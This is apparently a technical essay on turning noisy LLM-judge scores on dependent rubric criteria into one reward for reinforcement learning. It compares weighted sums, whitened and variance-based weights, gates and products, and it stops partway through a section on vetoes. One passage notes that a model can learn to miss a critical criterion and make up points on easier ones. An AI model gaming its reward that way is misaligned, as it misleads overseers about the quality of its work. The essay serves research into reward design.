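# Combining noisy judge scores on dependent criteria into an expected-utility reward

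## From verdicts on criteria to a single reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. No program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is good the way it can run code against tests. A rubric splits that question into smaller ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for assessing performance across several dimensions. In training, it is usually a checklist for one prompt, and each criterion describes a condition that a response may or may not meet. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11.48 criteria per rubric in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language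 model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for every prompt.

A second language model, called the judge, scores the responses because people could hardly keep pace with training. Lv and colleagues, for example, score 896 responses at each of 350 training steps, more than 300,000 in all. The judge receives the prompt, the response and one or more criteria, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each criterion. This number is the criterion score, written $p_i$ for criterion $i$. A score that can only be 0 or 1 is called a verdict. Gunjal and colleagues train on verdicts, while Lv and colleagues use finer scores, which they get in different ways depending on the task. On medical prompts, the judge gives a probability that the response meets the criterion. On writing tasks it can give a grade from 1 to 10, which the code rescales, and on legal cases it can award partial points. A score of 0.7 may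 therefore mean different things on different benchmarks.

Each criterion also has a utility weight $w_i$, the number of points at stake, which someone has to choose. Gunjal and colleagues label criteria by importance and assign each label a number by hand, with 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. A negative weight marks a violation, such as recommending a dangerous drug. A high score on that criterion lowers the reward because the violation is probably present.

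### Why training needs one number

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better responses more probable and its worse ones less probable, so it needs a way to tell which are better. A list of criterion scores often doesn't determine this. If one response gets the facts right and another gives sounder advice, neither is better on every criterion, and comparing them requires deciding how much factual accuracy counts relative to good advice. The aggregation rule makes this tradeoff, and Shan and Shao treat it as a separate part of the system from the judge. They note that the rule could also produce a preference between two responses or a list of numbers, but the algorithm used in most of the work on rubric rewards takes one number per response.

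That algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced: it samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes a reward $r_i$ for each. It then turns each reward into an advantage, the signed number that decides how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

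$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Only differences within the group matter, so a reward of 0.7 counts in a response's favour when the group averages 0.5 and against it when the group averages 0.9.

Adding 0.1 to the reward of every response has no effect, and neither does doubling all the rewards, so anyone designing an aggregation rule should worry less about the scale of the rewards and more about ties. If every response in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the prompt contributes no gradient, apart from a term that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

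The advantage calculation also magnifies small gaps in reward. In a group of two, rewards of 0.70 and 0.71 give advantages of −1 and +1, just as 0.2 and 0.9 would, so a gap of 0.01 that comes from a judge's inconsistency can change the model as much as a real difference in quality. Actual groups are larger, with 16 responses per prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) and in Gunjal and colleagues' work, and eight in Lv and colleagues'. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the samples are large because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with its peers.

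### A blood test and four criteria

Lv and colleagues give a small example of two dependent medical criteria. One checks whether the response explains that a potassium reading of 3.9 mmol/L is normal, and the other checks whether it concludes that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause of the symptoms. They label the first a strong prerequisite for the second. This section adds two more criteria so that the example can distinguish the aggregation rules but is still small enough to calculate by hand. The added criteria and all the weights and scores are illustrative. In the example, a patient with leg cramps asks whether low potassium is to blame.

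| Criterion | Condition | Depends on | Weight $w_i$ | Score $p_i$ | $w_i p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | States that a potassium reading of 3.9 mmol/L is normal | – | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| C2 | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | C1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C3 | Says that supplements are not needed | C1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| C4 | Advises looking for another cause | C2, C3 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
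| Total | | | 12 | | 8.5 |

C1 is the parent of C2 and C3, which are both parents of C4. The credit for a child criterion depends on whether the parent's condition holds. For example, advice to skip supplements is worth less if the response has not established that the reading is fine.

A judge can be unsure whether a text states something. Suppose the response includes the sentence, "Your potassium came back at 3.9, so I would look elsewhere." This implies that the reading is normal without quite stating it. A judge could reasonably score this sentence 0.4 on C1 and 0.9 on C2.

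### Events, probabilities and expected utility

Each score is supposed to reflect a fact, namely whether the response meets criterion $i$. The event that it does is called the latent criterion event, written $C_i = 1$. It is latent because nobody observes it directly, and the judge's score is evidence about it. Lv and colleagues read the score as an estimate of the event's probability, so 0.4 on C1 means a 40% chance that the response states that the reading is normal.

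A bare score of 0.9 from a judge could estimate a criterion's marginal probability, which averages over every other event, or its conditional probability given whether another criterion holds. In an invented example, 100 responses are so alike that a judge cannot rank them. Fifty state that the reading is normal (C1), and 45 of those also conclude that low potassium is an unlikely cause (C2). Of the other fifty, only five reach that conclusion. The marginal probability of C2 is then 50 in 100, or 0.5. Its conditional probability is 45 in 50, or 0.9, if C1 holds and 5 in 50, or 0.1, if C1 fails. If the criteria were independent, all three probabilities would be equal.

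Expected utility puts points on the outcomes and averages them. Count 4 points for C1 and 3 for C2, as in the table. Among the same 100 responses, 45 meet both criteria and earn 7 points, five meet only C1 and earn 4, five meet only C2 and earn 3, and 45 earn nothing. The average is

$$0.45 \times 7 + 0.05 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 3 + 0.45 \times 0 = 3.5$$

points, which is the expected utility. (The shortcut $4 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.5$ gives the same 3.5, because expectation is linear.) An expected-utility reward does this for the whole rubric: it takes the utility of each possible pattern of criterion events and weights it by the probability of that pattern.

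### The flat sum

The simplest aggregation rule multiplies each criterion score by its weight, adds up the products and divides by the total positive weight:

$$S_{\text{flat}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The division makes rewards comparable between prompts with short and long rubrics. For the potassium response, the formula gives 8.5/12 = 0.708.

Published versions differ in details. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights, which is equivalent in their case because they phrase pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation") and so have no negative weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) also scores avoiding a violation, but then subtracts an offset so that avoiding it adds nothing and committing it lowers the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the negative weights and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Under GRPO, clipping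 creates ties at the bottom, since a response at −0.1 and a much worse one at −0.5 both get a reward of 0.

How much a criterion counts depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge can correctly separate good from bad on every criterion, but by more on some criteria than on others. If scores on one criterion run from 0.4 to 0.6 and on another from 0.1 to 0.9, then at equal weights the second moves the sum four times as far.

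In the potassium example, 6.9 of the 8.5 points come from C2, C3 and C4. All three depend, directly or through a parent, on a fact with a score of only 0.4, and the flat sum doesn't account for that dependence.

### Noise and dependence

Unreliable judges are only part of the difficulty. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric-based judging, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models mark the output of three research systems against 931 criteria. The models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Comparing a judge with human graders is a more direct test. On 819 decisions about students' chemistry answers, one of the same models matched the human mark 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after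 seeing five marked examples.

This is noise, an error in the score for a single criterion, and summing the scores reduces some of it quite well. If each of the four potassium scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors partly cancel, and the flat sum has a standard deviation of about 0.10. Averaging several judges' scores can reduce it further. However, errors in the same direction do not cancel. In a test on 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found their judge too generous on average. *MetaRubric* examines a worse case, in which a judge may keep giving credit for a criterion after the researchers have removed the evidence that the criterion requires.

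Dependence among the criteria would be a problem even with a perfect judge. Suppose such a judge gives 0 on C1 and 1 on C2, C3 and C4. The flat sum is 8/12 = 0.667, so the response gets two thirds of the points for conclusions whose basis it never stated. Lv and colleagues call this false credit propagation and stress that it can occur even when each criterion score is reasonable on its own. Whether the 8 points are a mistake depends on what the rubric's writer meant them to reward. Sound advice may be worth something to the patient even when the response skips the reasoning, and someone who thinks so will be less troubled by 0.667.

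(The judge can also create a dependence of its own, when a good impression on one criterion spills over into the marks for others. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate call to reduce this halo effect.)

Noise and dependence interact in the reward because a flat sum lets points on one criterion replace points on any other. Suppose a second response to the same patient scores 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 on C1 to C4. Its total is 3.4 + 2.1 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 8.5, which again gives a flat sum of 0.708. This response is strong on the basic fact and middling on what follows from it, the reverse of the original response, but GRPO gives both the same advantage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that such trades can let a response miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones, and that a model that learns to do this is gaming its reward.

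Researchers have combined the scores in four ways. The first is a weighted sum, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes as the default, and in which each criterion counts by its points regardless of the others. The second uses gates, vetoes and products, so that one failure can cancel credit earned on other criteria. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels credit for both the answer and the positive criteria. The third, from Lv and colleagues, builds a Bayesian network over the latent criterion events, which lowers the probability of a child when its parents are doubtful, and then computes the expected utility. The fourth, from Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treats the verdicts like a student's test answers and infers from them one hidden quality of the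 response, which becomes the reward.

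## The case for a weighted sum

The flat sum is exactly the expected-utility reward, up to a constant scale, if a response's utility is the total of the points for the criteria it meets and each criterion score is the correct marginal probability. This holds however strongly the criteria depend on each other. Under these assumptions, it is correct for the flat sum to give the potassium response most of its points for conclusions that rest on a doubtful fact.

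### Why the dependence drops out

In symbols, that utility is $U = \sum_i w_i C_i$, where $C_i$ is 0 for a criterion that the response fails. The proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i C_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[C_i]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[C_i] = 1 \cdot P(C_i = 1) + 0 \cdot P(C_i = 0) = p_i, \quad \text{so} \quad \mathbb{E}[U] = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

The first line uses linearity of expectation (the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages), which holds whether or not the terms are independent. The second line requires the scores to be marginal probabilities. Dividing by the total positive weight gives the flat sum. That total is the same for every response to a prompt, so the division doesn't change which response is better.

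With fixed marginal probabilities, correlation between criteria does not change the expected points. Suppose C1 and C2, worth 4 and 3 points, each have a marginal probability of 0.6, and a response always meets both or neither. It earns 7 points with probability 0.6, or 4.2 on average. If the criteria are independent instead, the average is 0.36 × 7 + 0.24 × 4 + 0.24 × 3, which is also 4.2, as is the weighted sum 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.6. Correlation does change the risk, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points in the correlated case and 2.4 in the independent one. An author who dislikes that risk has to build the dislike into the utilities, which are then no longer additive.

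Linearity also helps with noise. If the judge's errors average zero on each criterion, the error of the sum averages zero too, even when errors on different criteria are correlated. A product doesn't have this property. Suppose two criteria both have a true probability of 0.5, and the judge scores both at 0.7 half the time and both at 0.3 the other half. The sum of the two scores averages 1.0, which is correct, but their product averages 0.29 instead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

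### When points add up

The assumption about utility is the more demanding one for a rubric's author. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, survey the conditions that decision theorists have found it requires. They consider which of two lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, a person prefers.

A set of attributes is utility independent of the rest if preferences between lotteries on those attributes don't depend on the values of the others. For example, suppose a person has utility 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy and 0 for being neither. Health is utility independent of wealth because the person prefers a higher chance of health whether rich or poor. For a single criterion that a response either meets or doesn't, this condition is weak, since it holds as long as meeting the criterion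 is always an improvement. Most criteria in a sensible rubric would satisfy it.

Adding points requires a stronger condition, additive independence, which holds if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal probabilities, whatever the correlations. Bacchus and Grove state that the condition holds exactly when the utility is a sum with one term per attribute. The health and wealth example fails this condition. If all four outcomes have probability 1/4, the expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. If the person is healthy and wealthy with probability 1/2 and neither with probability 1/2, the marginal probabilities are the same but the expected utility is 2.5. Wealth adds 3 units of utility to a healthy person and only 1 to a sick one, so no fixed number of points for wealth can reproduce both.

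(These utilities do have a simple form. Add 1 to each and they become 6, 3, 2 and 1, which are the products of a factor of 3 or 1 for health and a factor of 2 or 1 for wealth. Sums and products are the only two forms possible when every subset of attributes is utility independent of the others.)

A rubric's author can easily have such a preference. Suppose the author thinks that the conclusion in C2 should earn its 3 points only if the response has stated that the potassium reading is normal (C1). Among the 100 similar responses from the earlier example, 45 meet both criteria and earn 7 points, five meet only C1 and earn 4, and the other 50 now earn nothing, for an average of 3.35. If C1 and C2 were independent with the same marginal probabilities of 0.5, the average would be 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.75. The weighted sum is 3.5 in both cases, which is 0.15 too high in the first and 0.75 too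 high in the second.

A sum can still be exact for this author if we change the list of criteria. We can replace C2 with the combined criterion "states that the reading is normal and concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause". Its marginal probability is 0.45, and 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.45 gives the correct 3.35. Bacchus and Grove prove more generally that a utility is a sum of terms over groups of attributes, which may overlap, exactly when a person cares only about the marginal probabilities of those groups. This is probably the best reply to anyone who thinks that dependent criteria rule out a sum. However, someone has to know which combinations matter, and the judge has to score long compound conditions accurately. For example, C4 depends on C2 and C3, which both depend on C1, so its combined criterion would contain all four conditions.

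### Explicit aggregation in Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues call their weighted sum explicit aggregation. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each criterion separately. They require each rubric criterion to be self-contained, so that a judge can assess it in isolation. This makes separate judging possible, but it doesn't make the utilities additive. For example, a judge can assess "concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause" in isolation even if the author values that conclusion only alongside C1.

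The ordinary reward for a task with a checkable answer is a special case of this sum, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program that compares the response with the known answer. With more criteria, the weights determine how far meeting one criterion makes up for missing another. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. In a rubric with one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.655, and so does one that misses only the important and optional criteria. Whether those two failures are equally bad is a judgement about medicine or science that can't be settled by statistics on verdicts.

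Using verdicts also weakens the link to expected utility. If a judge is 60% sure that a criterion is met and answers "yes", that verdict adds the criterion's full weight to the sum instead of 60% of it. The sum is still correct on average if the judge answers "yes" 60% of the time in such cases, but not if it always picks the more likely answer.

Gunjal and colleagues compare this with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric with its importance labels and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall in their experiments. They consider fixed sums easier to control and interpret, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle. A judge that sees the whole rubric could in principle withhold credit for C2 when C1 fails, but we can't tell from the rating alone whether it did.

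### Two complaints about double counting

Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, objects that fixed linear weights fail to capture correlations among reward dimensions. If utility is additive and the scores are correct marginals, the weights don't need to capture correlations, because correlations don't affect the expected value. However, the worry about correlated criteria is often about double counting, a term that covers two complaints that need different answers.

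One problem is that overlapping criteria can give a piece of advice more weight than the rubric's author thinks it deserves. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for saying that supplements are not needed and another 2 for advising against potassium tablets. A response that gives this advice once earns 4 points. If the author meant the advice to be worth 2, deleting one criterion or halving both weights would correct the rubric.

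Correlated verdicts are only a hint that this has happened. In replies about a cardiac arrest, the advice to call an ambulance and the instructions for chest compressions may appear together in almost every good response, and the rubric's author may well want full points for each. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) instead measures redundancy from the wording, by averaging the text similarity of all pairs of criteria whose similarity is at least 0.8. This is closer to what the author meant, but it can also mislead. Two criteria about the safe doses of two different drugs could share nearly all their words and still deserve separate points, so somebody still has to ask the author.

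The other complaint is about evidence, and it is the only one of the two that is statistical. When the total is used to measure which response is better overall, each verdict is a noisy vote. If a judge misreads one sentence and that sentence decides two verdicts, the same mistake counts twice. Two votes that share their errors provide less evidence than two with independent errors, so correlations matter, and researchers can estimate them from data.

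Yazdani and colleagues make a similar distinction between how much a criterion should count, which the points represent, and how informative its verdict is about quality. They prove that in their model, if two criteria differ in difficulty or in how sharply they separate good responses from bad, no fixed set of points makes the sum as informative as possible at every level of quality.

### Whitened weights

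*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed answer to the complaint about evidence. Its method, recursive rubric decomposition, starts with criteria that a language model proposes after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Filters then remove criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Many narrow criteria about the same response are likely to be correlated, which explains the interest in weights.

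Their analysis concerns a choice between two responses. Each criterion $k$ votes for one of them, and its edge $\mu_k$ measures how far the vote leans towards the better response on average. The rest of the vote is noise, and the matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the noise across criteria. If $\Sigma$ is the same whichever response is better, the probability that the weighted sum picks the wrong response is at most

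$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

The numerator is the combined edge, and the denominator grows when criteria with positively correlated noise have large weights. With $m$ criteria of equal weight, edge $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where every pair has correlation $\rho$, the bound becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}\right)$$

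The last fraction acts as the number of independent criteria. With 20 criteria, it is 20 if they are uncorrelated but only 3.0 if $\rho = 0.3$. At that correlation, adding more criteria cannot raise it above 3.3.

Finding the weights that minimize the bound requires knowing the edges, which means having pairs with known answers. Shen and colleagues avoid this by choosing

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

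where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying the scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ whitens them, which means turning them into combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The rule then gives each combination the same weight. They show that this is the safest choice in the worst case if the edges of the combinations are non-negative and there is no reason to expect any one of them to be larger than another.

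Suppose three criteria have equal variances, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The whitened weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. As the correlation approaches 1, the pair's weights fall only to 0.71 each, so two near-copies still count as 1.4 criteria. Whitening therefore reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it, so the filter for overlapping criteria is still needed.

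| Accuracy on JudgeBench (%) | No rubric | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 55.6 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B as judge | 57.4 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |

For GPT-4o, most of the improvement comes from the better rubric, which reaches 70.0% with equal weights. The test has 350 pairs, so the 0.9-point gap between whitened weights and a language model's weights is about three pairs. That would be weak evidence by itself, but the three weightings rank in the same order on a second benchmark with 10,200 human preferences, where whitening beats the language model's weights by 1.1 and 1.2 points. I find a further test more convincing than either lead alone, because it varies the amount of redundancy.

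When Shen and colleagues ran the process until the filters had rejected 20 proposals instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights stayed at 73.1%. They attribute the fall to noise from correlated criteria, which is where whitening should help most.

The bound concerns correlated noise, but Shen and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ from unlabelled scores. Two criteria can agree because they share an error or because both track real quality, and the covariance of the scores alone doesn't show which. The formula also contains no utility weights. It may be a good way to predict which response people prefer, but the result doesn't reflect an author's decision to assign 4 points to C1 and 2 to C3.

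### Weights that follow the current responses

Other researchers adjust the weights because of how GRPO learns. If every response in a group meets a criterion, or none does, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out of the advantages. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in groups of responses to 1,300 prompts, sampled from two models before any rubric training. Every response in a group passed on 17 to 26% of the criteria, and every response failed on another 20 to 33%. Together, these criteria held about half of the weight, and criteria with high weights were hardly less likely to cancel out than the rest.

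Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weight $w_j$ and multiplies it by a factor $\alpha_j$ that depends on how much the verdicts on criterion $j$ differ within the group. It first divides the standard deviation of the verdicts, $g_j$, by the weighted average $\bar{g}$ for criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. With the published settings, the target for the factor is

$$\hat{\alpha}_j = \text{clip}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar{g}},\ 0.67,\ 1.5\right)$$

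After each pass through the training prompts, $\alpha_j$ moves a fifth of the way to this target. The method then rescales the weights so that every category keeps an equal share of the reward. Suppose a category has two criteria of equal weight, and half of the responses meet the first while all meet the second. The targets are 1.48 and 0.67, so the factors, which start at 1, are about 1.10 and 0.93 after one update.

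Tyagi and colleagues report that reweighting widens the spread of rewards within a group by 25 to 37%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform widening, so this figure matters less than it may seem. Reweighting still shifts influence among the criteria on which responses differ, and between categories. A category with most of its weight on criteria that every response passes gains influence over the ranking. The final evaluation still uses fixed rubric scoring without the reweighting factors, so POW3R changes the training reward but not the definition of a good response.

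DIVA, from Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, also favours criteria that separate the candidate responses, and weights each criterion's scores by their variance. Cook and colleagues want to keep trivial or redundant items from diluting the reward. Variance weighting deals with the trivial items, since a criterion that everyone passes has no variance. It can't recognize duplicates, because two copies of a criterion have the same variance and both keep their weight. (Both groups report gains from training with their weights.)

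The weights depend heavily on the purpose of the adjustment, as two more rules show. *RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified form of POW3R as a baseline, with the factor $1 + 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that meet the criterion. *CompoWorld* (2026) sets the weight to a constant plus $1-p$, which favours criteria that the model often fails. The table compares the rules for a criterion uncorrelated with the others. Its values are comparable only within a column.

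| Share of responses that meet the criterion | Whitened weight | Variance, as in DIVA | Factor in *RuACT* | $1-p$, as in *CompoWorld* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.1 |

Whitening gives the smallest weight to the criterion that splits the group evenly, which evens out the influence of criteria with different spreads. DIVA gives that criterion the largest weight, which makes their influence more unequal. Neither method estimates how much the rubric's author values each criterion.

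Rules that reward variance also handle noisy judges badly. If a criterion is so vague that the judge answers at random, about half of the responses will pass. The criterion will then have nearly the largest variance possible, so the rule will raise its weight even though its scores are pure noise. POW3R limits the damage by capping its factor at 1.5. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's consistent errors also carry over into the weights.

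All of these rules give a criterion the same weight for every response in the group. If one response meets C1 and another does not, C2 is worth the same number of points to both.

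## The case for gates, vetoes and products

An author who credits C2 only when C1 holds may want the same rule for every conclusion about the blood test. The potassium rubric then has the utility

$$U = 4C_1 + 3C_1C_2 + 2C_1C_3 + 3C_1C_2C_3C_4$$

Each product of events equals 1 only if all of them hold, so the 3 points for C4 require all four conditions. The expected utility depends on joint probabilities, such as the probability that C1 and C2 both hold, and the separate scores don't determine those. A gate uses a threshold in place of this missing information, and a product assumes independence. A veto is for conditions so important that failing one should cancel everything else.

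### Gates in evaluation

In *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), Cho, Hu and colleagues test whether a generated image matches its prompt by splitting the prompt into yes-or-no questions, which another model answers by looking at the image. For "a blue motorcycle", the questions include whether there is a motorcycle and whether it is blue. The model may answer that there is no motorcycle and also that the motorcycle is blue. The researchers therefore arrange the questions in a graph, and after a "no" they skip every question that depends on it. Three experts checked the dependencies for 30 prompts and judged them all valid.

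The single question "is there a blue motorcycle?" would also work. It resembles the combined criteria that can make a weighted sum exact. Cho and colleagues avoid such questions because a "no" doesn't show whether the motorcycle or the colour is wrong. With a gate, the judge answers simple questions and the code combines the answers.

This gate only corrects an inconsistent judge. A blue motorcycle is a motorcycle, so a consistent judge would never pass the child criterion and fail its parent, and the gate would never change a score. In the potassium rubric, however, a response can conclude that low potassium is unlikely without stating that 3.9 is normal. A gate on C2 then withholds points for something the response did, so the rubric's author needs a reason to include it.

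Some instructions supply the reason themselves. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, present ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions with 5,306 yes-or-no scoring questions. One instruction asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. If a model takes the wrong branch, the quality of its work on that branch shouldn't count. Other instructions set several tasks in sequence, and the questions about each task depend on those about the task before it. The scoring rule is

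$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \in \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

where $r_q$ is the verdict on question $q$, $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions that $q$ depends on, and $\wedge$ means "and". A question passes only if its own verdict and all the verdicts it depends on are "yes".

Wen and colleagues compared this rule with human judgements on 500 pairs of responses. The rule agreed with people about which response was better, or that the two were tied, in 61.4% of pairs, compared with 57.4% without the gate and 51.2% for a single rating from 1 to 10. The gate's advantage is 20 pairs, which is encouraging but not decisive. The setting also favours gates, because annotators deliberately wrote the dependencies into the instructions. In a rubric for medical advice, somebody has to decide whether one criterion depends on another.

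### A gate on graded scores

A gate on graded scores needs a threshold $t$. If $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$, the gated score is

$$g_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \mathbf{1}[g_j \ge t]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the parent's gated score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then the flat sum with $g_i$ in place of $p_i$.

With a threshold of 0.5, C1 fails at 0.4, which sets C2 and C3 to zero, and their failure sets C4 to zero. Only C1's credit remains, so the reward falls from 0.708 to 1.6/12 = 0.133. The second response from the earlier comparison, with scores of 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, passes every gate and keeps its 0.708. The flat sum gave both responses the same reward, but someone who cares about the missing fact would probably prefer the gate's ranking.

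The formula tests the parents' gated scores. If it tested their original scores, C4 would keep its credit because C2 and C3 both score 0.9, and the reward would be 4.0/12 = 0.333. The response would earn points for a conclusion that depends, two steps back, on a fact that failed. The ComplexBench rule uses the original verdicts, so a failure reaches a grandchild only if $\text{Dep}(q)$ also lists the grandparent.

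The main objection to a threshold is the jump it creates. The reward rises from 1.96/12 = 0.163 when C1 scores 0.49 to 8.94/12 = 0.745 when C1 scores 0.51. The flat sum changes by less than 0.01 over the same interval.

Judges are rarely accurate to within 0.02. Suppose again that every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the errors are normally distributed. A score that should be 0.4 then lands above 0.5 about 31% of the time, and the gated reward has a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, compared with 0.10 for the flat sum. In a GRPO group of similar responses near the threshold, the advantages would depend mostly on which responses the judge's errors put above it.

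Using verdicts hides the threshold inside the judge but doesn't remove the problem. In ComplexBench, the automatic verdicts matched human ones on 87.8% of questions. Suppose a child and its two parents all truly pass, and each verdict has an independent 87.8% chance of being right. The child keeps its credit only if all three verdicts are right, which happens 68% of the time. Lv and colleagues found a much larger loss in practice. Where human labels showed that a dependency was satisfied, hard gating preserved only 23.1% of the child's utility. (Models that they trained with hard gating also scored lower than models trained with the flat sum.)

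### Products and joint probabilities

A product keeps the judge's doubt instead of rounding it to yes or no. If two conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product of their marginal probabilities, so two scores of 0.8 give 0.64. Without independence, the answer can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Each condition fails with probability 0.2. If the two failures never happen together, at least one happens with probability 0.4, and both conditions hold with probability 0.6. If the failures always happen together, both conditions hold with probability 0.8. For $n$ conditions, the limits are

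$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \ \le\ P(\text{all hold})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

The range of possible joint probabilities widens quickly as criteria are added. With ten scores of 0.9, the probability that all ten criteria are met can be anything from 0 to 0.9, and it is 0.35 if the criteria are independent. Correlation doesn't change the expected value of an additive utility, but it can affect this joint probability more than the scores do.

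Assuming independence often gives too low a probability that a response meets all the criteria, since a response that is good in one way is usually good in others. In the earlier example of 100 similar responses, the product for C1 and C2 is 0.25, but the correct value is 0.45.

Multiplying the scores within each term of the potassium utility gives

$$4(0.4) + 3(0.36) + 2(0.36) + 3(0.259) = 4.18$$

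points, or a reward of 0.348. If the four scores are correct marginal probabilities, the limits on the joint probabilities put the true expected utility between 0.258 and 0.400. The product estimate falls inside this range. The flat sum, at 0.708, is above every possible value, and the gated reward of 0.133 is below every possible value. The gate is too harsh here because it treats a 40% chance that C1 holds as no chance at all. Just above the threshold it is too generous: with C1 at 0.51, the gate gives 0.745, while the expected utility can't exceed 0.51.

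A cruder version multiplies all the scores in the rubric and uses the result as the reward:

$$S_{\text{product}} = \prod_i p_i$$

The crude product of all the scores estimates the chance that the response meets every criterion, so it is appropriate only if a response that misses any criterion is worthless. It gives the original potassium response 0.259 and the second response 0.214, which ranks the original higher despite its doubtful fact. Multiplying within each term of the utility reverses the order, giving the original 0.348 and the second 0.571. The crude product ignores the weights and treats parent and child criteria alike, so a low score on C1 lowers the result no more than an equally low score on C4 would.

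When the judge gives pass/fail verdicts, the crude product is 1 if the response passes every criterion and 0 otherwise, which creates many ties. If a rubric has 11 criteria and a response passes each one independently with probability 0.8, it passes all of them 8.6% of the time. In a group of eight such responses, there is a 49% chance that none passes them all, in which case every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

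In an even stricter test in ComplexBench, Wen and colleagues grouped instructions that differ only in the condition that selects the branch, and counted a group as correct only if the model passed every question in it. GPT-4 passed 76.5% of the questions on instructions with branches, but got only 14.9% of the groups with nested branches entirely right. The smaller models got none of these groups right. This scoring is informative in a benchmark, but as a training reward it would leave the smaller models with nothing to learn from.

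### Vetoes and absolute conditions

*V-Rubrics* uses a veto in training. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, the rule is

$$R = (1 - V)\,(0.5\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rub}})$$

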